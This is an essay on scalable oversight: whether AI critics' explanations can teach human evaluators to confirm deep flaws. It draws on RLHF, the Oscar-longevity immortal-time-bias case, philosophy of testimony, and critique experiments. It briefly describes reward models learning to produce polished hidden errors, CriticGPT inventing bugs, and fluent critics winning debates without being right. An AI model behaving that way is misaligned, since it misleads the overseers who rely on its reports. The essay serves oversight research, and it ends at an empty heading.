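# Whether an AI Critic's Explanations Can Teach People Enough to Confirm Deep Flaws

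## AI critics, human evaluators and flaws that need explaining

An AI critic is a model that examines a piece of work, often another model's output, and reports what is wrong with it. The evaluator is the person who reads that report and decides whether it is right. Researchers proposed AI critics because people increasingly have to judge AI output that they find hard to judge unaided, such as long computer programs or detailed factual answers. When a critic finds a bug and points to the faulty line, the evaluator has much less left to check. Sometimes, though, the evaluator lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake even after seeing the line, so the critic's explanation has to teach it.

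### How human judgments train a model

Developers use human judgments of AI output to measure how good a model is and to shape its next version. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. Next, they show evaluators pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

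To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that an evaluator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that an evaluator will prefer either one is 50%. If one leads by two points, the probability that it will be preferred is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices evaluators made. The formula does not include correctness. If evaluators regularly prefer a polished answer with a hidden error to a clumsy answer without one, the reward model will score polished errors highly and the language model will learn to produce them. Newer methods without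 a separate reward model learn from the same comparisons, so they have the same problem.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI raised this worry in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), described the broader goal of assistants that point out flaws, help people understand what is going on and answer their questions. This work is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, often with help from other AI systems.

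The proposal assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the work, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find. A programmer may hunt for an hour for a missing check, then confirm the problem in seconds once somebody names the line. But the programmer can do this only if they already know what the check is for.

### Deep flaws

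A critique can say where a flaw is and perhaps name it, give evidence the evaluator can test, such as an input that makes the program crash, or teach the evaluator what they need to know to see the flaw. A critique that tries to teach is an explanatory critique. A single critique can do all three. Pointing out the flaw is enough for an evaluator who already knows enough to recognise it. Evidence requires less prior knowledge, but it may leave the evaluator sure that something is wrong and unable to say what. Teaching can work for an evaluator who knows much less, but it takes time and attention.

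An item in the data of Saunders and colleagues shows that judging a critique can depend on what the reader already knows. A short story ends with the narrator thanking a king called "Minecraft Steve". A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Anyone who knows Minecraft agrees at once, but someone who has never heard of it can read all three texts carefully and still not know whether the critique is right.

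For that second reader the flaw is deep. A flaw is deep for a given evaluator if they have to learn something before they can recognise it, even when somebody points it out. The same flaw can therefore be deep for one evaluator and shallow for another. Depth is also separate from how serious a flaw is and how hard it is to find. A misplaced digit in a thousand pages of accounts is hard to find but shallow for nearly everyone. Recognising the Minecraft flaw requires learning one fact, while other flaws require learning a new concept and practising its use a little, or years of study.

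Experts face this problem too. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. A cardiologist can confidently rule out heart disease without being able to say what illness the patient has. A mistake about tumours in the same case file may be obvious to an oncologist but deep for the cardiologist.

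### The Oscar winners who seemed to live longer

A well-known medical study has a flaw that is deep for most readers but takes no advanced mathematics to understand. Redelmeier and Singh (2001), in *Survival in Academy Award–Winning Actors and Actresses*, asked whether a rise in social status lengthens life. They took every performer ever nominated for an acting Oscar and matched each with a castmate of the same sex and similar age. The study compared 235 winners, 527 nominees who never won and 887 controls who were never nominated. Life expectancy was 79.7 years for winners and 75.8 for controls, a gap of 3.9 years, and the winners' death rate was 28% lower. Adjusting for birth year, sex, ethnicity and the number of films in a career made little difference. Redelmeier and Singh thought that success might protect people, because stars have cooks, trainers, and managers who want them to behave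 well.

The study's flaw is in how it sorted people. It looked back over whole careers, put everyone who had ever won into one group, and in its main analysis measured every life from birth. But apart from a few posthumous awards, a performer has to be alive to win, so someone who wins at 60 cannot have died at 50. Epidemiologists call the years before the win immortal time. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) defines this as follow-up during which death or the outcome under study cannot occur by design. Immortal time bias arises when a study attributes those guaranteed years to the factor whose effect is being measured.

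An example with six invented actors shows the effect. At 65, the actors still alive enter a draw for two prizes that don't affect anyone's health.

| Actor | Age at death | Prize at 65 | Years lived after 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 50 | Dead before the draw | – |
| Brandt | 60 | Dead before the draw | – |
| Costa | 70 | Won | 5 |
| Doyle | 70 | Did not win | 5 |
| Evans | 80 | Won | 15 |
| Fry | 80 | Did not win | 15 |

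The prize did not lengthen anyone's life, even though the two winners lived 75 years on average and the other four lived 65. Abbott and Brandt died too early to enter the draw, and such early deaths can lower only the non-winners' average. A fair comparison counts the years lived after 65 and includes only people alive at that age. By that measure, the winners, Costa and Evans, lived ten more years on average, and so did Doyle and Fry.

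The same pattern appears in real careers. *The effect of winning an Oscar Award on survival* (Han, Small and colleagues, 2011) compares Henry Fonda with Dan Dailey, both first nominated at 35. Dailey died at 64 without an Oscar. Fonda won his first at 77 and died four months later. The 2001 comparison counts Fonda as a winner for his whole life, including the 13 years he had already outlived Dailey before winning.

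Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley (2006), in *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data and counted each performer as a winner only from the first win onwards. The reduction in winners' death rates relative to controls shrank from 26% to 15%, with a 95% confidence interval (−5% to 32%) that now included zero. The winners' advantage was 0.7 years of life over controls and 1.0 over nominees, but these figures count only the years between the win and 2001, so they are not closely comparable with the original 3.9 years. A simulation with randomly awarded prizes estimated the artefact more directly, at 1.7 years in the comparison with controls.

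Researchers still dispute whether winning an Oscar lengthens life. Han and colleagues estimated a gain of 4.2 years, with an interval from −0.4 to 8.4. Redelmeier and Singh (2022), in *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, used a model meant to account for immortal time and estimated a gain of 5.1 years. An evaluator of the 2001 paper therefore has to judge whether its headline comparison was unfair separately from whether winners live longer, because the method could be flawed even if they do. Little dispute remains about the method, since Redelmeier and Singh themselves now write that sorting performers once and for all can produce misleading estimates.

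This flaw was never deep for some people. The statistician William Farr described it in 1843, using the example of bishops who outlive curates and generals who outlive lieutenants. Yet external reviewers of the 2001 paper's methods missed it, and a later survey of this kind of bias in medical journals cleared the paper. Those failures show that the flaw was hard to find, but not that it was deep for the people who missed it, who might well have seen it at once if someone had pointed it out. Better evidence of depth is that the journal's editors published a note alongside the reanalysis to help less technical readers understand the argument.

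The same mistake appears in research on treatments, where it matters more than in research on film stars' lifespans. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, cite a survey of 200 observational studies of drugs in which more than 75% of the studies had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned starting point. They also describe an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time left in, the hazard ratio was 0.56, which looks like a large benefit. When the researchers set the analysis up like a randomised trial, the ratio was 1.12, which suggests no benefit.

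### Three critiques of the same study

Suppose an AI critic reviews the 2001 paper for an evaluator who is well educated but has never studied survival statistics. A critique that only points out the flaw could be very short.

> The main result suffers from immortal time bias. Winning is a time-varying exposure, and the analysis treats it as fixed from birth.

This is accurate, and an epidemiologist could act on it. The lay evaluator can confirm in the methods section that the study measures time from birth, but still sees no flaw, because birth seems the natural place to start measuring a life.

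A critique that supplies evidence gives the evaluator something to check.

> A second analysis in the paper counts winners as controls until their first win. In that analysis, the reduction in death rates falls from 28% to 20%, and the confidence interval reaches zero. The abstract reports only the 28%. By age 65, 145 non-winners had died, while 15 of the eventual winners had not yet won.

Anyone with the paper and its data can verify these numbers and see that the headline result depends on the choice of method. But the evaluator can't tell from them which method is right, and the second analysis may be the mistaken one. Redelmeier and Singh warned in 2001 that this kind of correction can introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

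The explanatory critique has to begin with something the evaluator already understands.

> People who hold an 80th birthday party live longer on average than people who never hold one, but only because nobody who dies at 60 gets to have the party. An Oscar is similar, since an actor has to live long enough to receive it. The study puts everyone who ever won into one group and measures their lives from birth. If an actor wins at 77 and dies the same year, the study counts all 77 years as a winner's life, although nearly all of them passed without an Oscar. An actor who dies at 64 without winning goes into the other group, despite having had no chance to win at 77. A fair comparison would start on the day of the win and compare the winner with actors of the same age who are alive that day and have not won. The problem would mostly disappear if all the Oscars went to 20-year-olds, because very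 few actors die before 20. If the study left out everyone who died before 50, the problem would be smaller but would remain, because some actors win after 50.

An evaluator who has followed this can go back to the paper and reason about it. Redelmeier and Singh ran a check that left out everyone who died before 50, and the gap fell to 2.3 years. The evaluator can see why that check is not conclusive. The evaluator can also argue against the critic that the bias may explain only part of the gap, because half of the winners had their first Oscar by 39 and 80% had one by 49, and few actors die that young.

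The lesson takes about ten times as many words as the bare pointer, and this flaw is easy to teach. The example of a birthday party explains most of the idea. The next, deeper flaw in the same debate is harder. According to Han and colleagues, the 2006 reanalysis still favours winners, because healthy actors make more films and so get more chances to win. Jack Palance won at 73 and was still acting in films, while Arthur O'Connell, another former nominee, had Alzheimer's disease by 70 and died at 73. Measuring survival from Palance's win does not make the two men comparable. Adjusting for past nominations and wins does not fully remove this bias either if a win changes an actor's chance of later nominations. To see why, a reader needs the lesson about immortal time first and then a good deal of causal inference.

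### When no expert can step in

An editor with doubts about the Oscar study could have asked a biostatistician, for whom the flaw is shallow. This option is becoming less available, because AI systems already surpass human experts in some areas, and Yin and colleagues expect future models to work on problems too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any single person to check in full. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

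Yin and colleagues offer one response that involves no teaching. Each specialist judges only whether the one answer in their own field is correct, and the researchers estimate an AI system's accuracy from the rejections. A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so with four options per question and a system that is right 80% of the time, by their formula, the method needs 3.5 times as many labels for the same precision. The method scores the system over many questions, but it does not help a person decide whether a particular flaw in a piece of work is real.

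The evaluator has a critic that may be more knowledgeable than any available colleague, but can't understand its claim without knowledge that only the critic has. The more often models outperform experts, the more flaws will be deep for everyone who could judge them, and the more human feedback will reward work whose errors nobody can see. The question is whether the critic's explanations can teach the evaluator enough, in the time available, to tell a true claim of a deep flaw from a false one.

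## Confirming a flaw versus taking the critic's word for it

An evaluator who reads the long critique of the Oscar study and agrees with it may have seen why the comparison is unfair. Or they may have trusted the critic, liked the birthday-party example, or learned to repeat the explanation without seeing why it is right. The developer gets the same "yes" in each case, and it is useful only if the evaluator would have said "no" to a critic that was wrong.

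### When agreement carries information

An evaluator confirms a flaw claim when they accept it for reasons that would have led them to reject it if it were false. To apply this definition, we have to imagine the critic making the same claim about work without the flaw, backed by the best explanation available, and ask whether the evaluator would have rejected it. Otherwise, an evaluator who accepted every claim from a perfect critic without reading any of them would count as confirming those claims, despite having checked nothing.

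Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, states the condition in terms of probability. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed just the same if the guru had been wrong. The same goes for someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if that figure is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. With an AI critic in the guru's place, the evaluator's agreement carries information only if

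P(evaluator accepts | critic claims a flaw, flaw is real) > P(evaluator accepts | critic claims a flaw, flaw is not real)

If 80 of a critic's 100 claims are true, an evaluator who accepts 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones will accept 76 true claims and 19 false ones. The accepted claims are 80% true, the same share as before the evaluation. An evaluator who accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones will accept 72 true claims and 6 false ones, so about 92% of the accepted claims are true. The odds that an accepted claim is true are 12 to 1, up from 4 to 1 for all the claims, because this evaluator is three times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. Confirmation is therefore a matter of degree, and it can't be measured by how often an evaluator agrees with the critic.

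An evaluator could pass this test by investigating the work without the critic's help, but can't do that for a deep flaw. Goldman describes another way to add information while agreeing with someone, which is to listen to their reasons, think of objections they never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. An explanatory critique is meant to give an evaluator the knowledge they initially lacked to do this.

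### Deferring to the critic

To defer is to accept a claim because of who or what makes it, and it is often sensible. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. This holds even if the layperson could not do the research behind the expert's belief, judge its quality, or perhaps even understand it. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

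Scientists defer to one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No author could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

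Hardwig points out that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if somebody at the end of it has the evidence. Deference is a problem in oversight because if a developer relies on an evaluator who relies on a critic, the chain ends at the critic, and the developer could have saved money by asking the critic directly. That might be acceptable if the critic has a long record of being right. Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best guide to expertise, since some claims that only experts can judge today become easy for anyone to judge later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Even if a good record gives the developer reason to trust the critic, the evaluator still has nothing to add about the claim at hand.

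Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the listener watches how the speaker argues, infers that the speaker knows the subject better than an opponent does, and concludes that the speaker is probably right.

Indirect justification is the hard case for distinguishing confirming from deferring. Suppose an evaluator cannot follow the critic's account of why healthy actors get more chances to win an Oscar and how this distorts the 2006 reanalysis. The evaluator asks another model to defend the reanalysis. The critic answers every point in its favour, but the defending model cannot answer any of the critic's points, so the evaluator accepts the claim. This evaluator has worked hard and may even satisfy the inequality,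 because false claims may be harder to defend. But the evaluator has learned about the critic rather than the reanalysis. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. If developers made the critic more fluent, it could win more of these exchanges without being right any more often. The evaluator is therefore deferring, though on better evidence than usual, because confirming a flaw requires grounds that concern the work itself.

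Direct justification is hard for laypeople because much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the listener is in no position to judge. Some are esoteric because the listener does not understand the words, as with "Winning is a time-varying exposure" for most readers of the Oscar study. Others are esoteric even though the listener understands the words. "Measuring from birth makes the comparison unfair" is plain English, but a reader who has never thought about the matter cannot tell whether it is true. The statement that the study measures from birth is exoteric, meaning that the listener can judge it, because anyone with a copy can check.

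Whether a claim is esoteric, meaning that the listener can't check it, depends on the listener's position. A predicted eclipse becomes exoteric on the day, when the listener can see whether it happens. An explanatory critique tries to make a claim checkable by teaching the listener more. Goldman explicitly sets this possibility aside because he assumes that novices lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they have to decide. The hope is that an evaluator can learn enough to judge one argument while remaining a novice in most of the field.

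### Being persuaded, and being able to repeat the explanation

An evaluator can also accept a claim for reasons that concern the work and still fail to confirm it. Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* quotes a passage from Plato's *Theaetetus* about a jury that hears a case only an eyewitness could know about. The jurors rely on hearsay, reach the right verdict and do their job well, but Plato denies that they have knowledge. The example is hard because nothing went wrong, yet equally skilful speeches could have won the same verdict against an innocent defendant.

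The evaluator of the Oscar study could be in the jurors' position. Suppose the critic had instead objected that the study failed to adjust for the money winners earned afterwards, since an Oscar makes actors richer and rich people live longer. This objection does not identify a flaw, though it sounds at least as reasonable as the point about birthday parties. The study was meant to test whether success lengthens life, and if it does so partly through money, adjusting for the money would remove part of that effect. If the evaluator would have accepted this objection as readily as the true one, then their acceptance of the true one was correct but did not depend on its being true.

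Repeating an explanation is easy to mistake for understanding it. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines a child who asks why the house burned down and is told that faulty wiring caused it. The child can now give the right answer but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, another philosopher, treats understanding why something is so as having control over the reasons, and lists six abilities that this involves. Boyd reprints the list, and each ability has a counterpart in the Oscar case.

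| Ability | What it would mean for the Oscar study |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | Follow the comparison with 80th birthday parties |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell a colleague why the years before a win should not count |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear that winners get credit for years they had to survive in order to win, and conclude that the comparison is unfair |
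| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Hear that a study compares grandparents' lifespans with everyone else's, and see that this is unfair too |
| Supply the reason for the conclusion | Hear that the comparison is unfair, and say why |
| Supply the reason in a similar case | Hear that the study of grandparents is unfair, and say why |

The child with the burned house lacks nearly all of these. A harder case is an evaluator who can explain the flaw in new words, give a new example, and condemn the study of grandparents as well. The critic then makes the same claim about an analysis that starts on the day of each win and compares the winner with living actors of the same age. The evaluator agrees again, "because you have to be alive to win". That is still true, but everyone in this analysis is alive at the start, so it no longer makes the comparison unfair. The evaluator has learned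 to recognise studies of prizes and lifespans and to say the right things about them, which an examiner who used only flawed studies would not discover.

Every example in the table has the flaw, so the examples cannot distinguish this evaluator from one who confirms it. Stephen Grimm's description of understanding, which Boyd also quotes, comes closer to what confirming requires. Grimm says that grasping how a system works means being able to anticipate how changing one part would, or would not, change another. An evaluator who grasps the flaw in the Oscar study can say which changes to the study would remove it.

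### Whether telling can pass on understanding

According to Malfatti's *On Understanding and Testimony*, the standard view among philosophers is that a speaker can pass knowledge to a hearer, but that understanding is difficult or impossible to pass on. A stranger who tells you where the station is has given you knowledge. Linda Zagzebski, one of the view's main defenders, holds that the most a good teacher can do for understanding is to recreate the conditions that produce it and hope it follows. If understanding cannot be passed on, a critic's explanations may seem unlikely to help people confirm a flaw for themselves.

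Hazlett calls this view pessimism and examines several arguments for it. One is that understanding is an achievement, and nobody can achieve something for someone else. Another is that understanding requires abilities, which come from practice. A third is that understanding often involves maps, diagrams and a sense of how parts fit together, whereas testimony consists of statements.

Optimists reply that these arguments overstate how demanding understanding is and oversimplify testimony. Some understanding takes no effort, as when you come home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it. Hazlett regards the abilities as results of understanding, not parts of it, and argues that people can sometimes acquire an ability just by being told something. For example, a cook can tell you that meat is rare when it feels like the muscle below your thumb as your thumb touches your index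 finger, medium rare when you add the middle finger, and so on. You can then test a steak without having practised. Explaining also involves more than telling, because it uses comparisons and metaphors, and the listener can ask questions and argue back.

Boyd's version of optimism is the most directly relevant to deep flaws. Boyd accepts that listeners have to grasp the connections for themselves, but argues that some do so as they take in the words. An experienced boxer who is told that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that you counter the left, may need nothing more, while a beginner would still have a lot to work out. On this view, how easily understanding passes depends on the knowledge and skills the listener already has.

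A deep flaw is by definition not easy for its evaluator to understand, so Boyd's argument does not show that a critic could convey it in a sentence. At most, it suggests breaking the explanation into steps, each easy for someone who has taken the previous ones. That is ordinary teaching, which pessimists also allow for. Greco, who also writes on how understanding is passed on, points out that history lectures and biology courses without a laboratory appear to produce understanding even though the students mostly listen. Greco finds this hard for any account to explain.

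Optimism could be true in a way that doesn't help oversight. Hazlett names three marks of taking something on another's word. You would give up the belief if you stopped trusting the speaker, you can refer anyone who challenges it back to the speaker, and you can blame the speaker if it turns out to be wrong. Hazlett argues that understanding can have all three. If so, an evaluator could understand a critic's explanation, in Hazlett's sense, and still be deferring to the critic. One practical check is to tell the evaluator, after the lesson, that half of this critic's claims are false. An evaluator who has confirmed the flaw might reread the study but would have little reason to change their mind, whereas one who had relied on the critic would lose most of their grounds for believing in the flaw. The dispute over testimony therefore matters less here than it first seems. Both sides agree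 that good teaching can lead people to understanding, and oversight needs understanding that no longer depends on trusting the teacher.

### How much understanding is enough

Confirming one flaw requires far less knowledge than mastering a field. Boyd's main example is a baseball pitcher who deliberately gives a dangerous batter a free trip to first base. A spectator who hears that the next batter is weaker can understand that decision without understanding baseball as a whole. Similarly, an evaluator who has followed the birthday-party explanation does not need to know how to calculate a hazard ratio to confirm the Oscar flaw.

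An evaluator who watches a program crash on the critic's suggested input has confirmed that something is wrong without needing this kind of understanding, because the crash is evidence about the program itself.

Most of the difficulty comes from what the explanation leaves out. Goldman notes that novices usually do not know what would defeat an expert's argument, or what would defeat those objections in turn. One example is Redelmeier and Singh's warning that correcting for immortal time might introduce an opposite bias. An evaluator who has never heard of this warning can follow the critic's argument perfectly and still not know whether the argument withstands it. The critic can raise the warning and answer it, but the evaluator must then trust that the critic has left out nothing else that matters.

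An evaluator who relies on the critic in this way can still confirm part of the claim. Suppose the evaluator follows the reasoning about immortal time but takes the critic's word that the study measured from birth. The evaluator would notice if the reasoning were bad, but would accept the claim even if the critic had misread the paper. Confirming a claim rules out only the mistakes the evaluator would have caught, so the amount of understanding needed depends on which mistakes the critic is likely to make. Larger claims also take more understanding to confirm. The evaluator would need to know a good deal about the data to confirm that "this bias explains the whole 3.9 years", but less to confirm that "this comparison favours winners".

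### The argument for teaching

The case for explanatory critiques rests on six premises and concludes that an evaluator can confirm a deep flaw by learning from the critic.

1. What shows the flaw can be put in a form people can learn. This would fail if a model recognised bad work by weighing thousands of faint patterns that add up to no reason a person could hold in mind. The critic could then report a verdict, or offer a simpler reason that does not really support it.

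2. Explanation can bridge the distance from what the evaluator already knows. If it can't, every sentence of the lesson will need a lesson of its own. Hardwig, remembering a losing struggle with first-year calculus, doubts that any amount of time and effort would be enough to grasp the evidence for relativity.

3. The lesson fits the time and attention available. An evaluator might be able to learn the material in a term but have only an afternoon, or might understand each page and lose the beginning of the argument before reaching the end.

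4. The evaluator's wrong beliefs give way. Someone who is sure that birth is the natural starting point for measuring a life may follow the whole explanation, find it interesting, and go on thinking that the study is sound. Here the evaluator rejects a true claim.

5. The evaluator is convinced because the explanation is right. The sign of failure is an evaluator who accepts well-written explanations of flaws that do not exist, such as the missing adjustment for winners' money, about as often as explanations of real ones.

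6. The evaluator can tell whether they have understood. Without this, some evaluators will report a confident judgment on an argument they never followed, and others will discard a sound judgment because they feel unsure of it.

All six premises have to hold for the same flaw, the same evaluator and the same session. If each held independently for nine flaws in ten, all six would hold for about 53% of flaws. The premises are probably not independent, since a lesson that crosses a shorter distance also takes less time, so the calculation shows only how quickly small failures add up.

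The failures also have different consequences. An evaluator who knows that they ran out of time or could not follow the explanation can answer "I can't tell". The developer then loses one judgment and can look for another way to check the work. So the argument can be useful without succeeding for every deep flaw, provided that evaluators know when it has failed. But an evaluator who is convinced by a false explanation, and feels sure they understood it, gives the developer a wrong answer that the developer cannot distinguish from a right one.

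## What experiments with AI critiques have measured

Researchers have tested AI critiques on people since 2022, mostly by counting the flaws people find or the questions they answer correctly with a model's help. Those counts can rise because a critique pointed something out, because people deferred to the model, or because they learned something. Researchers can distinguish these causes only if some of the model's claims are false and the people judging them lack the relevant knowledge, and few experiments meet both conditions.

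### Critiques of summaries and code

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people read a summary of a passage and wrote down the flaws they found. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. To check that the extra criticisms were useful, the researchers asked some summary writers to plant a hard-to-spot flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them.

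Although people edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, the model's help did not noticeably lower the quality of what they submitted. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted people valid, against 73% of those from people working alone. These percentages do not show how often people rejected the model's bad critiques, so they leave open whether people were accepting whatever it offered. The experiment also provides little evidence about deep flaws, because most of the model's critiques directed people to something missing from the summary, which anyone who can read the passage can check.

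In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise programs, and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs for it to find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the errors were a model's own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

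CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques removed some of the false claims and left others in. Their edited critiques contained fewer invented or trivial problems than the model's own, but more than critiques written by people without it.

One of CriticGPT's critiques was shallow in one part and deep in another. A program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked that the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that users could get around the check with similarly named folders or with symlinks. The point about names is easy to confirm, because "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir". The point about symlinks makes sense only to someone who knows that a symlink is an entry in one folder that leads to a file somewhere else. McAleese and colleagues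 noticed that their contractors sometimes lacked such knowledge, for instance about particular Python libraries.

The study did not test how such a contractor would judge a critique alone, because raters saw a description of the known bug while they judged the critiques. A rater with the description only has to check whether the critique matches it. McAleese and colleagues provided the description because they expected contractors to struggle with critiques that made obscure claims, and they found that raters agreed with one another less without one.

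Another part of the study had no answer key. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This setup is much closer to real oversight, but nobody independently established how many of the problems were real, so the 24% may include both flaws that people confirmed and claims they took on trust. McAleese and colleagues also left out bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to explain, which are the ones most likely to need teaching.

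### Answering questions with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, chose participants who lacked the knowledge the tasks required. Their design, called sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, so researchers can check the participants' answers against the experts'. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

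| | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, correct | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, correct | 75% | 77% |
| People's average confidence alone | 54% | 38% |
| People's average confidence with the model | 80% | 75% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, which made the study influential. But it was small. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person scored so high without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) that the model could add little. Each result therefore comes from four people answering 100 questions.

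On the stories, the assistant mostly helped participants find relevant passages. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the text for it. The assistant could teach more on the exam questions, where some participants asked for facts and definitions before they asked about the question itself. Learning what a legal term means and then working out the answer is much of what an explanatory critique is meant to help people do. But Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to check them.

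The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question, but accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. This is weak evidence about teaching either way, because the questions covered so many subjects that a lesson from one would rarely have helped with another.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts to see where the gain had come from. On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, though the opposite might be expected if participants had been learning from the assistant or catching its mistakes by questioning it. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they got the answer right and 5.60 when they got it wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear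 for the stories, where participants could hardly know the answer without help.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A rough calculation shows how far that could go. Suppose people knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. Their unaided score of 57% then gives

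k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.57, so k ≈ 0.43

Now suppose they kept their own answers to those 43% and copied the model's answers to the other 57%. Asked directly, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the model also happened to score 57%. If it did equally well on the questions people did not know, the combined score would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

People working with the model actually achieved this score, and they could have reached it without evaluating an argument. The assumptions are generous, since the model was probably weaker on questions that people also found hard. Still, the gain on the exam questions can't be counted as evidence of teaching. The finding about long conversations doesn't show that talking to the model misled people either, because harder questions probably produced both more messages and more mistakes.

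The strategy cannot work for deep flaws, because the evaluator would defer to the model every time and be exactly as accurate as the model. It also helps less with shallow flaws as models improve, because there are fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't.

### Checking answers in an unfamiliar subject

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants would rarely be able to answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who had its help were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Another group also read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, not significantly different from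 the model alone.

The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read a long answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and then researched the matter online without AI for about 20 minutes, which came to about 16 hours per person. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. People with the guidance got 73% of the answers right and people without it 74%. GPT-4 itself had been right on 75%, so they would have been about as accurate if they had simply accepted every answer.

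Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but it rarely exposed a mistake. Participants' notes suggest that this was because many of them treated a failure to find anything against an answer as evidence for it. One participant, who had not understood a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

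This experiment fairly tested whether non-experts can learn enough in a short time to catch an error, and on the whole they could not. It was a less fair test of explanatory critiques, because participants taught themselves from web pages with poor guidance. Specialists reviewed the guiding questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Both models also date from 2023. A current model could write a lesson on the exact point the reader was missing, but the experiment included no lessons of that kind.

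### Scientists judging AI reviews

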